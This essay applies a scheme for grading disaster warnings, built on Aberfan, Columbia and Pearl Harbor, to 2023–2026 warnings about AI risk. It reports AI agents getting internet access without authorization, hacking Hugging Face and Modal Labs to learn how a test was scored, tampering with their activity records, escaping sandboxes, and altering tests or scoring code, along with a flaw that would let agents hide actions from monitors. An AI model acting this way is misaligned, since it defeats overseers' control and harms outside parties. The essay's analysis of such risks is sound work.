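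However, insisting on strong evidence can delay recognition of real harms. One of Venning's 19 unconvincing reports from 1963 linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and it was not generally accepted for another six.

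## Working out why warnings were not acted on

Officials who hear many false alarms will sometimes have good reason to dismiss a true one. Calling a warning unheeded means that people did too little about it, but gives no reason. Documents from the time can usually show which of four things happened:

1. The warning never reached anyone who could act. Distribution lists and sworn testimony can establish this.
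2. The people it reached did not believe it. They may have written back to dispute the evidence.
3. They believed it but thought something else mattered more, such as cost or a deadline.
4. They acted on it, but did plainly less than it called for.

The Phoenix memo and dangers that staff conceal from their superiors are examples of the first. Merck's painkiller Vioxx looks like an example of the second. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes a Merck trial, published in 2000, in which heart attacks and strokes were four times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen, a rival drug. Merck replied that naproxen must protect the heart, and kept selling Vioxx until 2004. But Merck's chief scientist had told colleagues in an email that the risks "are clearly there". A company's public reply is therefore weak evidence of what its managers believed, and a grader should look for internal papers.

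In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell gives an example of the fourth. In December 1990 she warned NASA that foam from the space shuttle's fuel tank could knock off heat-shield tiles, some of which technicians had glued on badly. She put the chance of losing a shuttle this way at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA raised the technicians' pay and used her map of the most critical tiles to guide inspections. It did not develop an ultrasound test for the glue or give astronauts a way to repair tiles in orbit. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because foam had hit the carbon panels on the edge of its left wing at launch. She had not generally studied those panels, so better-glued tiles might not have saved the shuttle.

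One refusal can have several reasons. While Columbia was in orbit, people working on the mission asked three times for pictures of the damage. According to Choo, managers turned down all three requests because they had not gone through the proper channels, because managers didn't think foam could do critical damage, and because taking pictures might delay the mission. To weigh such reasons, an investigator can ask whether the decision would have changed without each one. Disbelief was probably the deciding reason here, since managers who thought the crew was in danger would hardly have insisted on the proper channels.

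### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner's theory is mostly about the first two explanations. He analysed 84 accident inquiry reports published by the British government over eleven years, and studied three disasters closely in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976). Leadership Reverie's *It takes hard work to create chaos!* (2022) summarizes the three disasters. The first was at Hixon in 1968, when an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer over a new automatic level crossing, and 11 people died. The second was a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man, which killed 50 people in 1973. The third was the landslide at Aberfan in Wales.

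Turner divided the development of a disaster into six stages:

1. People hold certain beliefs about a hazard and take precautions that seem adequate.
2. Events that contradict those beliefs build up, but nobody notices them or people misunderstand them. Turner called this the incubation period, and it can last for years.
3. Some incident shows that the beliefs were wrong.
4. The harm begins.
5. Rescuers improvise.
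6. An inquiry leads people to revise their beliefs and precautions.

At Hixon, the hauliers concentrated on the risk that the load might come too close to the overhead electric wire and cause an arc, and did not consider that a long, slow lorry might still be on the crossing when a train came. Turner called such a distraction a decoy.

Aberfan had a longer incubation period. At 9.15 am on 21 October 1966, Tip 7, a heap of colliery waste 500 feet above the village, began to slide towards the Pantglas schools, as McLean (2009) recounts in *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*. It killed 116 children and 28 adults. Before the state took over the coal mines in 1947, a mining company had prepared an illustrated memorandum called "The Sliding of Colliery Rubbish Tips". The official tribunal, quoted in AGU (2016), an American Geophysical Union blog, thought there would probably have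 been no disaster if people had followed the memorandum. An engineer gave a copy to his son, who later became a senior engineer at the National Coal Board, which owned the tip. But the copy lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965.

In 1963, the local council's engineer wrote to the Coal Board about "Danger from Coal Slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". He named the place and the kind of harm, so the warning scores at least 2. Because he complained about slurry, a wet and very fine waste, the Coal Board's engineers treated the matter as a question about slurry. That question was another decoy, because nobody properly examined whether the whole tip was stable, even though it stood on springs.

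*Aberfan 50 years on* (Barnes, 2016) quotes a passage in which the tribunal blamed "failure to heed clear warnings" but called those responsible "not villains but decent men". Lord Robens, the Coal Board's chairman, eventually conceded under questioning that the board had accepted, before the inquiry opened, that the danger could have been detected before the disaster (AGU).

Turner's findings are easy to overstate because the 84 reports cover only failures, the same limitation that Perrow pointed out in accident investigations. Choo cites the reports to argue that organizational disasters can be foreseen. But Lauder (2011), in *Conceptualisation in Preparation for Risk Discourse*, collected more than 250 causes of such failures from academic work and concluded that some of these causes could be recognized only in hindsight.

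Turner also defined incubation as a chain of events that people had missed or misread. If the only cause of an event was a bad response to a warning that people had recognized, he was inclined to call it an accident rather than a disaster, according to a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*. His theory therefore hardly covers people who understood a warning and decided against acting. The same is true of a later summary of his work by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, which Ansell quotes in *Disaster Incubation*. Hopkins lists five reasons why information goes unused, such as managers never hearing bad news or nobody putting the pieces together, but he does not include cost.

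### True signals among false ones

The best-known account of why people fail to recognize a warning is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year. In one, from September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in each part of Pearl Harbor.

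In hindsight, this message looks like a bombing plan, but Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships in Manila, Panama and other ports, and other evidence pointed to attacks on the Philippines, Malaya, Thailand and the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called the true indications signals and the misleading ones noise. She concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant materials but failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones".

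Large organizations still have this problem. Lauder repeats a count of 4,222 issues that NASA classified as critical at the time of the Columbia accident. A manager who spent ten minutes on each would need about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. He also cites an estimate that 98% of information may disappear on its way up a six-level hierarchy. If people at each level passed on half of what they heard, about that much would be lost (0.5⁶ leaves 1.6%).

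David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, later objected that no amount of sifting would have revealed the attack on Pearl Harbor, because Japan had never mentioned it in any message the Americans could read. If he is right, the Americans failed mostly at collecting intelligence, and the signals Wohlstetter described were signs rather than explicit warnings.

However, there was an explicit warning that was not lost in the noise. In March 1941 two American commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and dangerous form of attack was an air raid launched from carriers, possibly at dawn and without a declaration of war. This warning scores 2, or 3 if an attack on the fleet counts as a clear enough statement of size. They wanted daily air searches of the sea in every direction but admitted that they had enough planes and crews to sustain them only very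 briefly. Their superiors did not reject the analysis, but they kept most of the planes for training and for the offensive they expected to launch if war came. Competing priorities therefore explain the lack of patrols better than noise does, although noise explains why nobody knew the date of the attack.

Clarke also attributes disbelief to what he calls "first occurrence syndrome". At an event reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said people discount a disaster that has "never happened before, in the memory of the people involved". His example is New Orleans, which had flooded before Katrina, but not as badly.

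A lifetime without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If a flood comes once in 200 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 40 years is 0.995⁴⁰, or 82%. If it comes once in 10,000 years, the chance is 99.6%. Someone who has lived safely beside a levee for 40 years can hardly tell which of these risks they face. Even a precedent doesn't always make people take notice. Another tip at Aberfan had slid in October 1944, but it stopped short of the village, and the Coal Board continued to tip waste on the same hillside.

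Clarke gave two other reasons at the same event. Several people may share responsibility, so none of them acts, or the decision maker may dislike the remedy on principle, as with a tax. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence who spoke with him, added that many Cassandras "have a special talent for burning bridges".

### When refusing is reasonable

Sometimes people refuse to act because the precaution is not worth its cost. If p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss, e is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent, and K is its cost, then acting pays when

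p × L × e > K

The simpler K / L rule assumes that the precaution works perfectly (e = 1).

Suppose an engineer warns a chemical company that one of its tanks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting in any given year. A burst would cost $500 million, including an allowance for deaths. A second wall around the tank would cost $2 million a year and prevent 80% of the loss. The expected saving is

0.001 × $500 million × 0.8 = $0.4 million a year

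which is a fifth of the cost. The company declines to build the wall, and the tank bursts the following year. Investigators then find a memo that named the right tank, the mechanism, the size of the disaster and a measure that would have worked. It scores 3, it was actionable, and the company did not heed it. The decision was still reasonable.

If 100 companies received the same memo and all of them refused to build the wall for 20 years, we would expect two bursts and $1 billion in losses. Building the walls would have cost $4 billion and prevented $0.8 billion of those losses. Two inquiries would each find an accurate warning that managers had rejected, while the other 98 or so memos would stay in the files.

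The answer changes if the company isn't sure of the engineer's figure. The wall is worth building if the chance of a burst is above 0.5% a year. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the average is 0.55%, so the company should build it. An inspection that showed which figure was right would be worth about $800,000 for the first year alone, because the company could then build the wall only if the chance was 1%. Many refusals that seem reasonable on a manager's best guess are mistakes because the manager could have checked the guess cheaply and didn't.

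### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

False alarms already count in this test, because they lower p. People who have heard too many may also ignore warnings that pass the test, such as tornado warnings.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for this effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for tornado strength and other influences on casualties. More people died in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. False alarms affected casualties about as much as warning times did, which suggests that forecasters cannot save many lives simply by warning more freely.

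Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but also that their impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the real rates. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarm ratio and whether residents protected themselves. If people don't know how often local warnings are false, it is hard to see how false alarms could discourage them from responding, and something else about counties with more false alarms may explain part of Simmons and Sutter's result. False alarms probably do have an effect, but a modest one.

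Much less is known about officials, who hear more warnings than the public and have more to lose if they act. A few cases suggest that false alarms can mislead them too. More than an hour before the air raid on Pearl Harbor, an American destroyer attacked a Japanese submarine near the harbour entrance and reported it. Officers ashore waited for confirmation, partly because earlier submarine reports had been false. In the spring of 1973, Israel's military intelligence chief correctly dismissed an alarm about an Egyptian attack. This raised his standing, and that October he dismissed the signs again, this time wrongly. These cases cannot show how often false alarms mislead officials, because people tell such stories only when the last alarm was true.

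### Judging a refusal without the outcome

American courts have a version of the cost test. In a 1947 case about an unattended barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. It is hard to apply this test using only what people knew at the time, because a judge who knows that the tank burst will tend to overestimate how probable that was.

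Starting with how the decision was made is easier, because a grader can check that from papers written before the disaster. When a refusal was defensible, the papers usually show that someone compared the danger with the cost of acting, even roughly. The people responsible will also have taken any cheap step that could tell them more, treated similar warnings alike, and counted losses that would fall on others. A company that considers only its own losses may find a precaution too expensive even when the harm it would prevent to people living nearby justifies the expense.

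Aberfan fails on nearly all of these counts. Even if each life is valued at only £10,000, a slide that killed 100 people in the school would have cost £1 million. A £500 inspection would probably have revealed the danger and so prevented the slide, which made it worth doing if the chance of such a slide was above 1 in 2,000. The Coal Board and its predecessor had been tipping on that hillside for about fifty years, with at least one major slide, so the chance was plainly not negligible. The board's engineers could have known everything in this calculation in 1965.

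The Columbia managers also handled their warnings badly. Taking pictures of the shuttle would have been a small burden compared with the loss of seven lives, and investigators later thought that a rescue by another shuttle, though risky, might have been possible. One of the managers' reasons for not getting the pictures was that the requests had not come through the proper channels, which had no bearing on the danger.

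Whether inaction at Pearl Harbor was defensible depends on the precaution. There were too few aircraft to search the whole sea every day, so not doing so was defensible. But the army had mobile radar sets in Hawaii that could detect planes more than 100 miles away, and in the days before the attack it ran them for only about three hours each morning.

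## Grading the present warnings about AI

A grader can score warnings about AI without hindsight because nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, whereas anyone reading the Pearl Harbor files already knows that the attack came. It is harder to judge whether the AI warnings are actionable, though, because whether a measure would work depends on the details of a disaster that hasn't happened and may never happen.

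### From one sentence to a mechanism

The most famous warning is also the vaguest. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They named the harm and its size but no particular system, mechanism, likelihood or measure, so the statement scores 1. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that the statement was short because people found it difficult to voice such concerns. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that the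 centre's director listed some pathways, including bioweapons, in an email to a news outlet. The score stays at 1 because separate documents are not scored together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a mechanism in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, nobody can choose exactly what a system ends up pursuing. They argue that a superintelligence (a system better than people at almost every mental task) would pursue something nobody intended and take the resources that people need to live. They think this is nearly certain if anyone builds one with methods like today's, but they don't predict when it would happen or exactly how people would die. They propose a worldwide halt, with international monitoring of advanced computer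 chips. The warning scores 3, or 2 if the mechanism has to include how people would die.

In February 2026 more than 100 experts led by Bengio published the second International AI Safety Report, backed by over 30 countries. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, existing systems could not yet do this but were improving at the relevant skills, and models had become better at finding loopholes in developers' tests. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, and the report makes no policy recommendations, by design. It scores 2 but isn't actionable, for the same reason as the CIA's brief of August 2001.

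More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports their worry that AI systems could take over AI research and become too capable for humans to control. It also notes that they asked for neither a stop nor a pause. They did not say when the tools should be used. The warning scores 2, or 1 if loss of control is too vague a harm.

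Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a more precise warning that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. (Agents are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, and misaligned ones pursue things their developers didn't intend.) He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

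His warning scores 3. It also has a deadline, which most of the others lack, but he gave no probability and wrote only that such a swarm "could be capable" of the attack. If no botnet has appeared by September 2027, his critics will call the warning a false alarm, and he will be able to answer that the capability existed or that the precautions worked.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, gave the fullest account of a mechanism. Its authors included Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. It cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1%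 in March.

How far such a loop would accelerate depends on a number r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest model, r is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more research effort, and each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the pace is steady, and below 1 it slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, at which each doubling would take 11 to 28% less time than the last. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, they calculate, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

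They fear that society would have no time to adapt, that people would lose control of AI systems, and that whoever had the best systems could escape the usual checks on power. The most extreme outcome they mention is human extinction. They give no overall probability. Their proposed measures include mandatory reporting on how far companies have automated their research, outside audits, and physically isolated environments for some tests.

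| Warning | Specificity | Likelihood | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | 1 | None given | No, it named no measure |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | 3 or 2 | Nearly certain, if anyone builds it | Doubtful, it needs every major power |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | 2 | Experts disagreed | No, it recommended nothing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 2 or 1 | None given | Partly, it asked for the means to slow down |
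| Amodei, September 2026 | 3 | None, but within 6 to 12 months | Yes for evaluators, doubtful for the rest |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | 3 | None given | Yes for reporting and isolation |

These scores are high compared with those for most past catastrophes, but the swine flu warning of 1976 also scored 3. The six warnings are also far from independent, so counting them as six separate pieces of evidence would make someone too worried. Bengio signed the statement, led the international report and co-wrote the September paper, and Clark co-founded the company that Amodei runs.

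### The case that the warnings are mistaken

The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to reorganize their work around those products. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Adoption is slower still in risky fields, and for good reason. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

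On the question of control, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between capability and power. They argue that a very capable system can do great harm only if it also has access to money, machines or networks, and that people decide how much access to give. They think a system that misread its instructions badly enough to destroy humanity would fail at smaller tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They accept that AI will cause accidents and that people will misuse it. They prefer defences that work whatever the source of an attack, such as better computer security, to restrictions on who may build AI, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies. They have also argued that published probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to derive them from.

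The two sides disagree less than it first seems about how quickly AI would change hospitals and factories. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The explosion they describe would happen inside AI companies, which can put a new model to work on research almost as soon as they have trained it, so the history of electric motors is a weak guide to it. A better objection is that computing power for experiments is scarce. If testing new ideas takes proportionally more computing as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more data.

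Other critics question motives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists possible readings of Amodei's essay, including that it was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market flotation. A company preparing to sell shares might issue the same warning even if there were no danger, since a product that could take over the internet sounds valuable. This is a reason to give less weight to an executive's warning, but not to the same warning from a university scientist with nothing to sell.

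The dispute matters most for expensive measures. If there is a 1% chance of a $200 billion loss, preventing it entirely would be worth up to $2 billion. Outside evaluators surely cost less than that, so even someone who thinks Amodei is probably wrong could support them. A worldwide halt would cost far more, and the case for it depends on who is right.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues, summarizing the investigations, write that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety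 slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test. The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated, and METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The breach hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so it is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. But it is a useful test case because the documents written before it are recent and public.

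The clearest early sign appeared in OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model. During a hacking test the target failed to start, and the model found a misconfiguration in the surrounding system and used it to get the answer another way. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but added that it reflected elements of power-seeking, because the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible. In June 2025 METR reported that recent models had tried to raise their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code. Both parts of the breach, getting round the limits of a test and interfering with the scoring, had therefore already happened on a small scale, and as with the burned O-rings, people had seen the behaviour repeatedly without serious harm.

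Neither document warned of an attack on outsiders, but there were general warnings. According to Semafor's summary, Amodei said in a January 2026 essay that AI might seize power. That warning scores 1. Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further, with a story about an AI that escapes from the company training it. Their story scores 2 for this event. None of these documents described agents attacking an outside company to learn how a test was scored.

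OpenAI had taken the obvious precaution, isolation, but it didn't work. Later events suggest the company could have discovered this beforehand. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape and reach the live internet. The pause lasted 11 days. A similar exercise in the spring, with weaker models, might have found fewer flaws, but it would have taken few resources. The breach is therefore closer to an unheeded warning than to a surprise in mechanism, but only slightly, because nobody had explicitly told OpenAI to run such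 an exercise.

The September escape is harder to excuse because by then OpenAI had its own breach to learn from. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety. That was a real response, but it was not enough to prevent the escape.

Both sides can find support in the breach. The agents got internet access that OpenAI had not given them, which counts against the argument that people decide how much power a system has. But the weaknesses were the kind that security engineers deal with every day, and the repairs were the ordinary ones that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

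### What the companies have done

Besides the pauses, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Of the responses so far, this is the closest to postponing a launch.

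Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI said it would do the same. There is already some evidence that outsiders with access find problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi argues that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits work if a company decides to game them.

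None of this has clearly slowed the technology. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent a breach like July's, which involved a model OpenAI had not released.

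A company that slows down alone bears all the losses from its delay but removes only part of the danger. If three companies each account for a third of the danger, one that stops removes at most a third, and less if its customers and staff move to the other two. This is why the employees addressed their statement to the government. OpenAI endorsed it, writing that if progress becomes fast enough, at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Amodei still opposes a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and proposed legal speed limits instead.

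### What governments have done

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Even so, the two governments agreed that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The nearest precedent among the graded cases is the "gentleman's agreement" on the DC-10's cargo door, which also followed an alarming incident that killed nobody, although in that case the engineers had a fix.

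Congress has drafted AI bills but passed none into law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The July breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill would apparently not have applied to the event that prompted it. Chan and colleagues find a similar gap in existing reporting rules, which either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside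 a company or do not specify what the company must report.

States have moved faster. California and New York have laws on the most advanced models. In September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the summer's incidents a "warning shot to us all". Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked for a veto. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

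Federal law could still weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would have stopped states from adding obligations on audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, but the new text isn't out. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It is unclear what the new majority will do, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

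### Ignored, partly heeded or disputed

Most of these warnings have not been ignored. Legislators have drafted bills in response, and some of the people best placed to act are giving the warnings themselves. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement and kept building more capable systems. They presumably believed the danger was real but thought that stopping on their own would achieve little, or that the benefits were worth the risk.

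The warning from Yudkowsky and Soares fits the grade "disputed". No government has adopted the halt they call for, so the warning is unheeded in the sense used for past cases. But serious researchers reject its premise, and a government can reasonably refuse a halt on those grounds.

The warnings about agents escaping control have been partly heeded. OpenAI stopped training, repaired its systems and reportedly held back a model, while Anthropic let evaluators in. Governments have done clearly less than Chan and colleagues asked, particularly on reporting, which is the least demanding of the measures and would help settle the argument about r. But their paper and Amodei's essay are only about three months old, whereas Rajan's audience had two years to respond. The period Amodei was worried about begins in March 2027.

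## Setting a prior for an AI catastrophe

The prior consists of four probabilities, one for each class of outcome, that add up to 100%. They are conditional on an AI catastrophe happening, so readers can use them whether they think the chance of one is 1% or 90%.

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* uses history to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 51 events since 1500 that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population, or about one a decade. New technology did not directly cause most of them, which he thinks should lower the estimate for AI. But AI also shares features with things that did cause catastrophes. It can copy itself, as a virus can, and AI systems might coordinate in groups, as armies do.

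His data also hint at how large an AI catastrophe might be. Events that killed 1% of humanity were about four times as rare as those that killed 0.1%, and events that killed 10% were ten times rarer still. If AI catastrophes followed a similar pattern, between 75% and 90% of those that passed the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion would be less than ten times above it. The typical case would be something like a very damaging cyberattack. This is a long extrapolation from wars and famines that killed millions, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, would reject it. Still, a prior for catastrophes in general probably mostly reflects the chance of smaller ones.

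### The case for an unheeded warning

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies already show the faults that preceded three famous failures. These are the Challenger launch, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They describe four mechanisms:

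- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- People treat the lack of a disaster so far as proof of safety.
- The division of labour keeps information from those who could act on it.
- Regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

The 737 MAX is their main example of the last mechanism. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues see a similar arrangement in AI, where companies write, apply and enforce the safety policies that are meant to restrain them. They also think that each model released without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one, much as each safe shuttle flight with burned O-rings made it harder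 to argue for caution.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC* that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima are wrongly seen as freak accidents, because people knew the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, its depositors panicked, and it collapsed. Kroll and colleagues find the same habits in AI companies, which they say hurry products to market and sideline research on harms.

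If both papers are right, an employee would probably have described an AI catastrophe in a memo before it happened. This prior assumes a failure, so papers that study only failures can inform it, but their choice of cases matters. Barkett and colleagues picked cases with unusually full records, where an ignored memo is most likely to turn up, and they say these cases cannot show how often the mechanisms end in disaster.

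Kroll and colleagues also describe a different kind of disaster, in which a system fails even though every part works as designed, because the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw. They write that if the designers had foreseen such behaviour, they would probably have redesigned the system. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people knew the hazards, unless "hazard" means only the general kind of danger and not the mechanism behind it.

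The signs of drift in AI companies are ambiguous too. Barkett and colleagues concede that the departures of safety researchers and the frequent revisions of safety policies would also fit companies that were learning. They suggest that a learning company would change its policies after new safety findings, while a drifting one would loosen them in response to competition. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically yet.

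### The case for a surprise

Engineers who warn of a disaster can usually point to an earlier failure. Dan Applegate wrote his memo about the DC-10 fifteen days after one had lost its cargo door in flight. People who warn about AI have less evidence, because no AI system is publicly known to have caused a catastrophe of this size.

The developers also understand their systems less well than aircraft engineers understand theirs. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares them with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers knew every component and traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what went wrong inside it.

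This is somewhat overstated, since investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents did during the Hugging Face breach. But developers who cannot explain a model's behaviour will have trouble predicting how it might fail. They may correctly predict a harm but be wrong about how it would happen.

Specialists in AI safety seem to agree that the known scenarios may be incomplete. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discusses an August 2020 survey by Carlier, Clarke (a different Clarke) and Schuett. They asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five well-known scenarios and "other scenarios". The median answer for "other" was 20%, higher than for any of the five, and most of the alternatives respondents described had never been written up in public. The survey is six years old and concerns catastrophes much larger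 than the threshold used here. However, 20% may be too low for surprises in general, because a catastrophe could fit one of the five broad scenarios and still happen in a way nobody had described.

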